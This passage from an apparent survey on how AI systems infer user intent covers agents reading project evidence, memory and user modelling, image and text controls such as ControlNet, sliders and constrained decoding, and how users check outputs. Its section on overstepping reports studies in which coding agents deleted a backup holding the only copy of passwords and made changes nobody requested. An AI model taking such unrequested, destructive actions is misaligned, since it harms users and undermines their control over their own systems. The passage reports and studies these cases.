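The partial-instruction prompt told models to treat the user's messages as evidence and to investigate the project. On the first submission, they met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than when told to follow the instruction literally. However, the literal prompt also banned them from inferring anything further from documentation, records or failed experiments. The comparison therefore measures the gain from encouraging inference over forbidding it, and a user who adds "treat this as evidence" to an ordinary prompt should expect a smaller gain. Even under the ban, the frontier models met 26% to 50% of the requirements, although the instructions covered only about 14%. Ordinary competent programming probably satisfied some of the requirements that the instructions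 left out.

Feedback helped mainly with the problem the user had just reported. By the next submission, the frontier models had met 37% to 59% of the requirements reported as unmet, but at most 18% of the other unmet requirements, which nobody had mentioned. Two submissions later, 40% of the reported requirements were still unmet. The same models met 84% of these when the complete instruction stated them, so they were usually capable of meeting them.

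In one task, the user reports that a program sometimes finishes with a response without releasing its network connection. The full rule is that the program must release the connection whenever it finishes, fails, or abandons a response halfway. An agent can fix and test the reported case but miss the other two.

A good fix can also address more than the problem the user reported. In a task about checking server settings every night, GPT-5.6-Luna at first met one of five requirements. When the user complained about duplicate records of the same problem, the model adopted the project's own rules for records. This removed the duplicates and also satisfied a requirement the user never mentioned, about closing and reopening records. By the fourth submission, it met all five requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first but never met a third, and it twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

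Liu and colleagues also had three models investigate and write a plan before they could edit anything. None of the models succeeded on more tasks than it had without a plan. The share of requirements met fell by 13.5 points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It rose from 41.6% to 45.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna, but that model averaged 44.7% over three repeats without a plan, so the rise is probably noise. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

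An audit of 100 failed attempts, from all twelve models in the study, gives the main causes:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a rule of its own instead of the project's documented rule | 25 |
| The agent's own test run displayed the violation, but it never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent repaired only the reported case | 11 |
| The agent implemented the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
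| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

More than half of the breakdowns came from four small models. The first two kinds of failure in the table account for 46 of the 100 attempts. In both, the agent overrode evidence it could have used, so giving it more files or reading time would not be enough.

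Models also use evidence more easily when it appears as an error. After four submissions, the frontier models reached 87% of the score they achieved with complete instructions on software tasks, but only 57% on research tasks. Running a program can expose a faulty payment module, whereas an experiment without a proper control runs without producing an error.

Developers can write standing instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads in every session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) describes these files as memory written by the developer, so that the agent doesn't have to infer everything from the code. But they can hold only what somebody already knows, so the shop's file would probably mention double charging only after it had happened once.

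### Memory and models of the user

Past work and conversations can reveal a person's habits and tastes, which gives the AI a better default. In Castro and colleagues' model of prompting, a user who doesn't state her preference gets the population mean. If the mean is 0 and she prefers 2, the squared error is 4. If the AI instead defaults to the average of her earlier work, 1.8, the error falls to 0.04. But if she wants something ordinary this time, at 0, her personal default raises the error from 0 to 3.24. The AI therefore has to judge whether the user's history applies to the present request.

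Models are poor at judging when earlier messages matter. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, over periods of up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the people's messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When one did, the relevant message was typically more than 2,000 messages back. Models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the researchers labelled the same earlier messages "memories", even when the reply didn't need them. The paper also cites HorizonBench, a test in which all 25 models tended to choose a user's old preference after it had changed.

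Memory matters more in some settings than in others. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) examined 50 group chats that regularly used an assistant and classed 7,926 of 10,191 requests (78%) as drawing on information from the group. This figure covers only requests, while the 3.4% covers all messages to a companion, including small talk. Some of the requests in the 78% may also have needed only recent information.

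An assistant with access to a person's accounts can look up their habits instead of remembering them. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a computer filled with the emails, bank transactions, calendar and orders of a fictional office manager. One of the 184 tasks is to find out what he usually tips on food deliveries. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models tested, fully solved 55.4% of the tasks, but only 36% of those that involved seven or more applications. Newer models may do better.

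Other systems build a model of the user from everything on the screen. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns such observations into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. A wedding invitation supports "is invited to a friend's wedding" with full confidence and "needs to buy or rent a suit" with much less. Eighteen people checked statements that the system had inferred from 200 of their emails, and judged 76% of them accurate. A simpler version that treated each email separately reached 74%, so the full system's main advantage was that its confidence scores matched its accuracy better. People judged all the statements with the highest confidence correct, so an assistant could act on those and ask about the rest.

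An accurate record of what people do may not show why they do it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and inferred their motives. For a doctoral student preparing a presentation, an ordinary assistant proposed an outline, while one given her inferred motives proposed a practice session with questions her committee might ask. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated proposals based on inferred motives 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for ordinary proposals. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Participants rated proposals rather than finished work, and the agent completed only 72% of the actions it attempted.

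*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant could learn when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week in their everyday work. It learned from the suggestions they accepted or dismissed and from the times they had to ask for help. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that were welcome with the share of needs it caught, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. In one of the researchers' own trials, it first learned to offer help whenever "TODO" appeared on the screen, and later to stay silent if the user was only reading the document.

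The rise is large, but the study had no comparison group using an assistant that didn't learn, so some of the rise could come from people getting used to the system. The score also counts a missed need only if the person asked for help. It measures whether offers of help came at a good time, not how well the assistant then did the work.

### Overstepping the request

An agent that looks beyond the instruction to infer what a user wants may also do things the user didn't ask for. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four coding products to tidy a folder that contained rubbish and an old backup file. Three of the four deleted the backup, which held the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

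They ran 500 such harmless tasks. In a paired comparison, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not. How a product handles permission also made a large difference. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products.

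Serious overreach seems less common in ordinary use. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions with three recent models, and about seven in ten continuations got the lowest possible score for overreach. But Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat questions such as "why is this slow?" as instructions to change something.

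Inferring a requirement is different from inferring permission, so these results don't conflict with the case for reading the logs. The shop's owner had authorised a retry module, and the logs help determine how it should work. A file's age may suggest that it is rubbish, but that doesn't authorise anyone to delete it. The payment logs might also show that the shop has already charged some customers twice. Refunding them would be a new action that spends the owner's money, so the agent should report the problem and let the owner decide.

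Where the boundary is unclear, the agent can state its assumption, for example "I check whether the first payment went through before retrying". It can also prefer steps the user can undo, such as moving the old backup to another folder instead of deleting it. A wrong guess then takes a few minutes to correct. The agent should ask before making a payment or sending an email, because neither precaution is enough in those cases.

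### Privacy and unwelcome conclusions

Shaikh and colleagues' system had a filter for information that users wouldn't expect it to record, but participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One participant was surprised to see friends' names. Another found that the system had mistaken the contents of a phishing email for personal interests. Correct statements could also be unwelcome. In a separate trial with five people, the system correctly described one participant as struggling to fix bugs in a research project, and the participant found such statements judgmental.

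Inferring motives carries a further risk, because the inference can include a judgement about how someone ought to live. Zhao and colleagues' system inferred that one participant's cooking with friends was harming his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem. An assistant acting on that inference might have started limiting time with friends in his calendar.

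Shao and colleagues store the observations on the user's computer. They argue that such systems need explicit consent that users can withdraw, clear disclosure of what the system observes and keeps, and controls to inspect, correct or reset what it has learned. These measures protect the user better than they protect other people. Friends whose messages appear on the screen haven't consented to being observed, even if the data is stored locally.

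Many tasks need far less access than a week of screenshots. An assistant could infer the poster's unstated requirements from the school's last few posters and the printer's instructions, which the parent can attach.

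## Sketches, reference images, schemas and other structured controls

Old posters and a printer's instructions can settle the paper size, but they don't show where on the page the parent wants the girl. The parent can draw a box there instead of describing the position. The box is a structured control because it has a fixed meaning, which is to mark one specific area of the page. Such controls help most with details that are hard to describe in words.

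| What the user wants to fix | Why words do it badly | A control that does it better |
|---|---|---|
| Position | "At the left" covers a large part of the page | A rough layout |
| Shape | "Leaning over the cello" fits many poses | A sketch or stick figure |
| Identity | "A girl with brown hair" fits millions of girls | A photograph |
| Amount | "A bit warmer" has no agreed size | A slider |
| Format | "Give me the seats" could return a number or a sentence | A schema |

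Suppose the parent draws a tall box at the left for the girl, a circle above it for the lamp, and an empty box at the upper right. Each box fixes four edges, and the circle fixes a centre and a size. A written prompt might say the girl sits at the left and takes up a third of the width, with a lamp above her and the upper right corner empty. This leaves open how tall she is, how large the empty corner is and whose left the parent means. The parent could type measurements, but the image models that Cheng and colleagues tested had trouble placing an object even in a named corner.

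A box in the layout doesn't show that the instrument is a cello or that the light is yellow, so the parent still needs a prompt.

Some controls also constrain the output more strictly than others. Ordinary program code can enforce a mask or a schema, so the model cannot override it. With a sketch, a photograph or a slider, the output depends on how the model has learned to respond, and it may respond badly.

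### How an image model follows a sketch

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets Stable Diffusion follow a drawing as well as a prompt. Training data for this was scarce. The largest collections of pictures paired with inputs such as human poses held about 100,000 examples, while the collection used to train Stable Diffusion was 50,000 times larger. Retraining the whole model on so few pictures could make it lose much of what it had learned.

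ControlNet therefore freezes the original model and trains a copy of part of it. For one block of the network, the calculation is

$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the block's usual input, $c$ is the drawing converted into numbers, $\Theta$ is the frozen weights and $\Theta_c$ is the copy's weights. The small layers $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ start with all their weights at zero, so at first $Z_2$ outputs zero and the result is exactly the same as the original model's. As training moves these weights away from zero, the drawing begins to affect the picture. ControlNet copies 13 of Stable Diffusion's 25 blocks.

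During training, half of the prompts were blank, which helped the copy learn to recognize what a drawing showed without help from words. The same design works with edges, scribbles, stick-figure poses and depth maps (which record each point's distance from the camera). A program can combine a pose with a depth map by adding the outputs of two ControlNets.

Twelve people ranked the results of five methods on 20 hand-drawn sketches, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). ControlNet averaged 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch and 4.22 for image quality. With Sketch-Guided Diffusion, another of the methods, stronger guidance raised fidelity from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered quality from 3.21 to 2.52.

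Even ControlNet followed its input only roughly. In another test, Zhang and colleagues supplied maps that labelled each region of a scene, then used separate software to recover a map from each generated picture. They scored the overlap between the two maps from 0 to 1. ControlNet scored 0.35, the best of the methods tested, while the original photographs scored 0.58. So the parent's girl would probably appear near her box, but the picture might not follow every edge.

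### Masks and reference images

A mask marks the part of a picture that may change. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, describe one way to enforce it in a model that works by removing noise. At each step, the program replaces the working image $z$ with

$$M z + (1-M)\,z_{\text{orig}}$$

where $z_{\text{orig}}$ is the original image with a matching amount of noise. Where the mask $M$ is 1, the edit goes ahead. Where it is 0, the program puts the original back, whatever the model tried to do there. Values in between blend the two, which softens the border.

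Many models do this on a compressed version of the image, so fine details outside the mask can still shift slightly when the program expands the image. Choosing the area to mask is a harder problem. If the parent masks only the lamp and asks for yellow light, the lamp turns yellow but the girl's face stays blue. A mask that covers everything the lamp lights would leave little of the poster protected.

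Reference images are the natural way to specify identity. If the poster should show the school's own cellist, a photograph conveys her face better than any description. Early methods such as Textual Inversion and DreamBooth adapted the model to a small set of the user's pictures. Many current tools accept a photograph with the request.

A photograph is more ambiguous than a mask, though. The parent's picture of the kitchen lamp shows the right glow, but also the lamp's shape, the table and the wall. The parent has to add an instruction like "copy only the colour of the light", and the model has to separate that colour from the rest of the picture.

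### Sliders that stick, jump and turn back

Many sliders work by changing the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. To make a slider for warm light, a developer can average the activations for pictures with warm light and subtract the average for pictures without it. The difference is a direction $s$. The slider then adds some amount $\alpha$ of it to the activations $h$:

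$$h' = h + \alpha s$$

Other sliders scale a small set of extra weights. Users expect equal movements of either kind of slider to produce equal changes in the picture, but the changes are often unequal.

Serrano-Lozano and colleagues identify three faults in sliders. In a dead zone, the handle moves but the picture hardly changes. In a jump, a small movement changes the picture a great deal. In a reversal, moving the handle forward undoes part of the edit. They tested seven sliders on 300 edits. Tune, a commercial slider in Adobe Firefly, had the least even steps of the seven.

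UniSlider trains the model so that visible change grows in proportion to the strength of the edit, then adjusts which strength each slider position stands for to correct any remaining unevenness. Suppose strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 produce 0%, 2%, 4%, 90% and 100% of the change. If the slider's position were used directly as the strength, the first half of the slider would change almost nothing and the next quarter would make most of the change. If the change is even between 0.5 and 0.75, half of the total change is reached at a strength of about 0.63, so UniSlider sets the middle of the slider to that strength.

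Relabelling a slider's positions can't fix a slider whose effect reverses as it moves. When Serrano-Lozano and colleagues relabelled an earlier method, SliderEdit, its steps became more even but its score for reversals got 34% worse. In a study with 25 observers and 881 comparisons, UniSlider had a win rate of about 83% for spreading change evenly, against 62% for the runner-up. The observer study is better evidence than the automatic scores, because the main automatic score for evenness used the same similarity measure as UniSlider's training.

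Part of the cause is that developers often train only the two ends of a slider. Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *SliderEdit++* that two sliders can give the same results at both ends but quite different ones in between. During training, they pick two random slider positions and push the result at the midpoint towards the average of the results at those positions. Their method also discourages sliders from interfering with each other, so that changing the lamp doesn't alter the girl's hair. It scored 18.5% higher overall than the best earlier method on their own benchmark.

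A straight direction in activation space can also misrepresent an attribute's intermediate levels. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, observe that the weather between sunny and stormy is a sky with a few clouds, not a weak storm. They generated pictures at five levels of several attributes, such as hair from straight to coily, and found that the activations for the middle levels did not lie on the line between the two extremes. A slider that followed this line kept the hair straight for most of its range, then suddenly made it curly.

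A curve fitted through the five levels predicted the direction of changes in hair better than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the predicted changes had a similarity to the real ones of 0.88 for the curve and 0.20 for the line. For human age, where the levels lay closer to a line, the straight slider still reached its target. The curve needs more preparation because each one used 800 sets of five pictures.

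A slider's effect also depends on how the developer defines it. In *Measured Sliders* (2026), a slider defined by text had almost no effect, while one trained on measurements of the image moved in the requested direction. Training on measurements suits properties that a program can measure, such as brightness or colour temperature, but for a "festive" slider somebody would have to decide what to measure.

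### Concepts that prompts do not reach

Changing activations can do more than adjust the strength of an edit. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared it with prompting in experiments on coloured shapes. They define *concept reachability* as the share of images generated with a given method that contain a target combination, such as a red triangle behind a green square.

To steer the model, they collected example images of the target and froze the model's weights. They then searched for a list of numbers that, when added to the encoding of the prompt, made the model better at reconstructing those examples. They added the same list whenever they wanted the model to produce that target. With balanced training data, this worked about as well as prompting, and both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time.

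Prompting and steering differed when certain pictures were missing from the training data. One set of models was trained on pictures with squares behind other shapes but never in front of them. Prompting these models for a square in front failed, but steering succeeded more than half the time. When blue and circles always appeared together at the back, steering could separate them moderately well, but prompting could not.

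So the models could draw some combinations that no prompt in the experiment brought out. An apparent limit on the producible set may therefore be a steering problem. However, part of the search's success came from using pictures of the target, which an ordinary user wouldn't have, and a user who already had them would hardly need the method.

Steering also had limits. For some combinations missing from the training data, every method had a success rate close to zero. Success fell sharply when fewer than about 1% of the training images contained a concept. Sparse captions hurt both steering and prompting, and average accuracy fell below 30% when captions named fewer than two of the four details. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also used steering to improve some Stable Diffusion pictures, including one of a person who should have been walking left, but the precise numbers come from the experiments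 with shapes.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) note in *MidSteer* that simple methods for steering a model's internal activations often disturb unrelated features. They derive a way to replace one concept with another while changing the activations as little as possible.

### What image tools offered in late 2026

Commercial tools have adopted the controls that are easiest to explain. 9to5Mac reports that ChatGPT Images 2.5 added templates for popular formats and a Sketch feature, which lets users draw in ChatGPT and use the drawing as a reference. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI describes the model as better at preserving the subjects of reference photos. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published in November, it promises more precise edits that keep characters and products consistent. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own products, and they include no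 measurements of how closely the models follow a sketch.

Sliders for the strength of an edit are less common. Zarei and colleagues describe FLUX.2, Nano Banana and GPT-Image as producing one fixed edit for each instruction. A parent who finds the new light too yellow has to ask for "slightly less yellow" and check the result. Firefly's Tune offers a strength control, but it works unevenly.

### Examples, templates and schemas

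With text, an example works much like a reference image. Someone writing a toast can paste in one they liked to show the length and tone they want without describing either. The model still has to infer which features to copy, and it may copy a joke as well as the tone. A template is stricter because it fixes some of the text and leaves gaps, such as the date and place on a poster, and a program can ensure that the model fills only those gaps.

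A schema defines the form of an output so precisely that software can check it. If a school's website needs the number of seats for each concert, the schema might require a field called "seats" that contains a whole number. *Constrained decoding* enforces this while the model writes. Before each token, a program removes every option that would break the schema, and the model draws from the rest.

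Here are three steps, with invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Next tokens the model would consider | After removing invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `{"seats":` | `"` 50%, `1` 30%, `2` 10%, `about` 10% | `1` 75%, `2` 25% |
| `{"seats":1` | `20` 60%, `50` 20%, `hundred` 20% | `20` 75%, `50` 25% |
| `{"seats":120` | `people` 60%, `}` 30%, `0` 10% | `}` 75%, `0` 25% |

At the first step, the program removes the quotation mark because it would have started a piece of text instead of a number. The remaining probabilities, 30% and 10%, become 75% and 25%. If the model draws `1`, `20` and `}`, the result is `{"seats":120}`, which the website can use. But if the hall has 150 seats, the record is wrong even though it is still valid.

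*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models. Between 78.6% and 92.9% of their outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and 100% did with them. Enforcing the constraints with the XGrammar library typically slowed the models by less than 4%, while using another library, Outlines, slowed four of the five by 9% to 13%. Neither library fixed the cases where a model had misunderstood the instruction, a result that *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema".

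Some researchers worry that constraints also make the answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained models did better than unconstrained ones when the prompt asked for the same format that the program enforced. Models can still do worse when they have to reason inside a schema instead of in free text. Small models in particular may need room for intermediate steps, which a single field for a number doesn't provide. A sensible design lets the model work in free text and constrains only the final record.

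A schema can even cause an error. If it requires a number that the school's notes don't give, the model has to make one up. The designer can prevent this by allowing an empty value, but has to think of it beforehand.

### Selecting the words to change

A writer who likes a whole page except for two words needs a way to change only those words, which constraints on form don't provide. In an ordinary chat, the writer has to describe where the words are and hope the model doesn't change the others. *DirectGPT* (2023) presents an interface where the writer selects the words with the mouse and types "synonym". The program sends the model the whole passage with a blank where the selection was and asks for only the replacement text. It then inserts the reply into the blank, so the rest of the page can't change.

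The interface also has an undo button, and users can drag objects from a picture into the prompt. After each request, the command appears in a toolbar for reuse. For example, a user who has asked for a line between two points can click the toolbar button and pick two new points.

Twelve people compared DirectGPT with a replica of ChatGPT, both running GPT-3.5 Turbo. They edited passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Frankenstein*, short JavaScript programs, and simple drawings of a flower and a smiley face. Each person did twelve tasks with each interface and had up to three minutes per task.

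| Average per task | DirectGPT | ChatGPT replica |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Prompts | 1.90 | 3.67 |
| Words per prompt | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| Closeness to the target, as rated by the user (1 to 5) | 4.84 | 3.89 |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 8% | 35% |

Participants rated DirectGPT 92 out of 100 for usability and the replica 53. With DirectGPT, they were faster on all three kinds of material, but their results on code were not clearly closer to the target (a difference of 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.66). Some explained that code is easy to refer to in words, as in "the first inner for loop". Prose and a drawing of five identical petals have no such labels.

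Three-quarters of the tasks called for local changes, which suits an interface built around selection. The participants had all programmed and used ChatGPT before, and they could see the target. The model was also weak, and when some people asked it to remove the smiley's nose, it often removed the eyes too. A newer model would make fewer such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today, but selecting a word would still take less effort than describing where it is. DirectGPT also added several features at once, so the study can't separate the effect of selection from that of the toolbar or the undo button, although 68% of prompts applied to a selection.

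### What controls cost

Users have to learn what a control does, and its name may not make that clear. OpenAI's API for image edits has a setting called "complexity", which sets how much computation goes into planning the image, but a user could easily think it makes the picture busier. DirectGPT's participants watched a 30-second video before each set of tasks. That is little time for a writer who edits every day, but a parent who makes one poster a year may reasonably prefer to type.

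Controls also cover only what their designer foresaw. A slider for warm light doesn't help a parent who wants the girl in a picture to look less nervous, and a schema without a field for wheelchair access will leave out that information even if the model has it. Users can ask for anything in a prompt, though less precisely. Some selections are also easier to make in words, such as "all red circles" in a drawing with fifty of them.

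A control can contradict the prompt. If the parent draws the girl's box at the left but writes "girl in the centre", they can't tell in advance which one the model will follow. Zhang and colleagues tried ControlNet with prompts that conflicted with the content of the sketch, and judged that it still worked. That is reassuring when the drawing fixes a shape and the words change what it depicts, but it doesn't show what happens when both specify the position. A tool that detects such a conflict should therefore point it out before generating the image.

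Users can also be precise too early. A layout makes the parent place the girl somewhere, even if they have no preference, and the model then treats a casually placed box as a requirement. A parent who is still undecided may do better to choose among a few varied posters and draw the layout afterwards.

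## How people check whether the output meets their goal

Every method for closing the gap depends on the user noticing what is wrong. A parent who doesn't see that the cellist's bow is missing won't pick another candidate, ask for an edit or redraw the layout. Users still have to check the output when a model asks questions or follows a schema, because a model can break a requirement after asking good questions, and a record that fits the schema can still contain the wrong number of seats.

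Norman's gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of judging whether a result meets one's goal, is narrow for a poster but much wider for a long report or a program. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of asking a model to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. A typical program keeps one copy of each number, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. But a user who wanted to remove every number that repeats would expect 1, 3, 4. Programs written for either interpretation run without errors and give the same result on a list with no repeats, so a quick trial may not reveal the mistake.

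People also seem to check less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared ordinary conversations with those in which Claude made an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool. In conversations with artifacts, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic notes in *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* that these are correlations. Some users may have checked by running the program, which the conversation wouldn't show.

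Careful checking can take more effort than the output is worth. In interviews reported in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), one participant put the same question to several models and compared the answers. Another had stopped using models to find research papers because identifying the fake ones took as long as searching by hand. Twenty-two participants had stopped using models for some tasks but still used them for others.

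### Answering questions can make people check less

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's clarifying questions affect how carefully people read the answer. They recruited 180 people online and gave each of them three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting a flat or planning a group dinner. Half the participants answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away.

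Each decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an open preference. In the smart lock task, for example, installation had to happen within a week, but participants could choose whether to install the lock themselves. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts.

Each participant got three recommendations, one of which met all the requirements while the other two each broke one. For example, a faulty recommendation might be a lock that participants could install themselves, as required, but that took two weeks to arrive. In the group whose assistant asked questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. The requirements stayed on screen beside the answer.

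| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong answers where the participant named the error | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

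All these differences are statistically significant except the one for naming the error (p = 0.14). The effects are moderate, at 0.54 standard deviations for review time and 0.38 for overall acceptance. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so people may have felt that this task was settled without thinking better of the assistant as a whole.

People who had answered questions accepted wrong answers more often when the error was in a part they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They also named the error less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. The group without questions accepted 39% of wrong answers, which is close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance came from errors in the parts the questions had covered.

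Part of the rise in acceptance comes from the benefit that questions are supposed to bring, rather than from carelessness. Without questions, the assistant picked the open preferences at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes for reasons of taste. They did so in 19% of cases, compared with 11% after questions. The same problem affects the comparison within the group, because the part that no question covered also followed a random preference, which may have led people to check it more closely. Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of reading a personalised answer.

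Some participants also accepted errors they had seen. After the researchers explained each planted error, participants said whether they had noticed it. They had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases where they said they had noticed the error, and in 90% of cases where they said they had only suspected a problem. Hindsight may have inflated these reports, but they suggest that people rarely act on a vague doubt.

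Participants in the experiment sent a prewritten request and received about 200 words assembled from prepared paragraphs. The researchers supplied the requirements, nobody had to use the chosen lock, and the small bonus didn't depend on finding errors. Someone with a real deadline might check more carefully, but a short answer displayed next to a list of requirements is also easier to check than most real output. The study covered only broken requirements, not factual errors. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

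Both groups received the same number of wrong answers, but in real use, questions should prevent some errors. If people accept 39% of wrong answers without questions and 52% with them, questions must prevent a quarter of the errors to keep the number of accepted errors the same. A useful question can easily do that, but a question asked mainly to seem attentive may do harm. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts they asked about.

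### Criteria that change while people judge

Even careful checkers may not know at the start what to check for. They need criteria to judge outputs, but they work out some of those criteria by judging outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *criteria drift*.

In one study, nine people who build products with language models had up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen and 100 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model was supposed to name up to three well-known people or things in each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. EvalGen suggested criteria for judging the outputs, which participants could edit. While participants marked outputs as good or bad, the tool wrote several automatic checks for each criterion and kept those that best matched their marks.

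Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. The hashtag rule was also ambiguous. Given "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to omit Nike, while another wanted Nike listed without the hash sign. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

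On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of only 3.8 for how well the finished checks matched their marks. One participant had twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks, so even the marks didn't always reflect what people thought.

A study of nine people doing one task can't show how common drift is, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs. It raises the question of whether this is real learning or just a reaction to the outputs they happened to see. Either could explain the relaxed proper-noun rule. Perhaps "all" was too strict from the start, or perhaps the participants lowered their standard to what the model could do. Trying the relaxed rule on outputs from a better model might help them tell which.

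Drift also affects systems trained on people's past judgements. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) points out that studies often stop once a system tuned to people's ratings scores better, although the gain might vanish if people's standards have since changed. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from examples instead of asking for them in advance. It looks for what outputs with the same score share and how they differ from outputs with other scores.

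A parent who looks at a few posters before deciding what matters may realise that the date has to be readable from across a corridor. The parent should then recheck the posters already judged, because one that seemed fine may fail the new test, and a rejected one may pass. Several of Shankar and colleagues' participants revised their earlier marks in this way.

### Restating the request and its assumptions

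The easiest way to help people check the output is for the model to state briefly how it interpreted the request. To be useful, the statement has to make clear which of the possible readings the model chose. For the list of numbers, "I'll keep one copy of each number" would reveal the mismatch before the user reads any code, but "I'll remove the duplicates" would not, because it repeats the ambiguous word.

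People can also approve a bad restatement, especially a long one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Participants saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

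One group of participants had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI must have assumed. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". People who looked for assumptions missed fewer of the planted errors than people who did the what-if exercise, but neither group differed reliably from the control group.

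The results are also inconsistent. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures, but its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise, but these results make it hard to be confident that it works better than a plain "Proceed" button.

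People also can't tell from a restatement whether the output follows it. The restatement may include an empty corner that the model then fills with stars. The experiment doesn't show how often people notice such mismatches, because every draft matched its plan.

### Approving examples and tests

An example is harder to misread than a description. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a system that asks users to approve examples of what a program should do before showing them any code. It works as follows:

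1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Each test gives an input and a proposed result.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user says whether the proposed result is right, wrong or undefined for that input.
5. The system removes the programs that contradict the answer, then repeats the process or shows the programs that remain.

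If $G^+$ programs pass a test and $G^-$ fail it, the score for how evenly the test divides them is

$$s = \frac{\min(G^+, G^-)}{\max(G^+, G^-)}$$

Suppose there are eight programs for removing duplicates. Five keep one copy of each number, and three drop repeated numbers entirely. A test in which 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4 scores 3/5, or 0.6. A test on a list without repeats scores 0, because all eight programs pass it. The system therefore shows the user the test with the repeated 2. If the user says the result is wrong, the system discards the five programs that produce it.

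Fifteen programmers tried three versions of the process, one on each of three tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, only one of them correct. In the plain version, participants saw all five. In the other two, they first went through two tests, approving or rejecting a proposed result in one version and supplying the result themselves in the other.

| Average per task | No tests | Approve or reject results | Supply results |
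|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the programs correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

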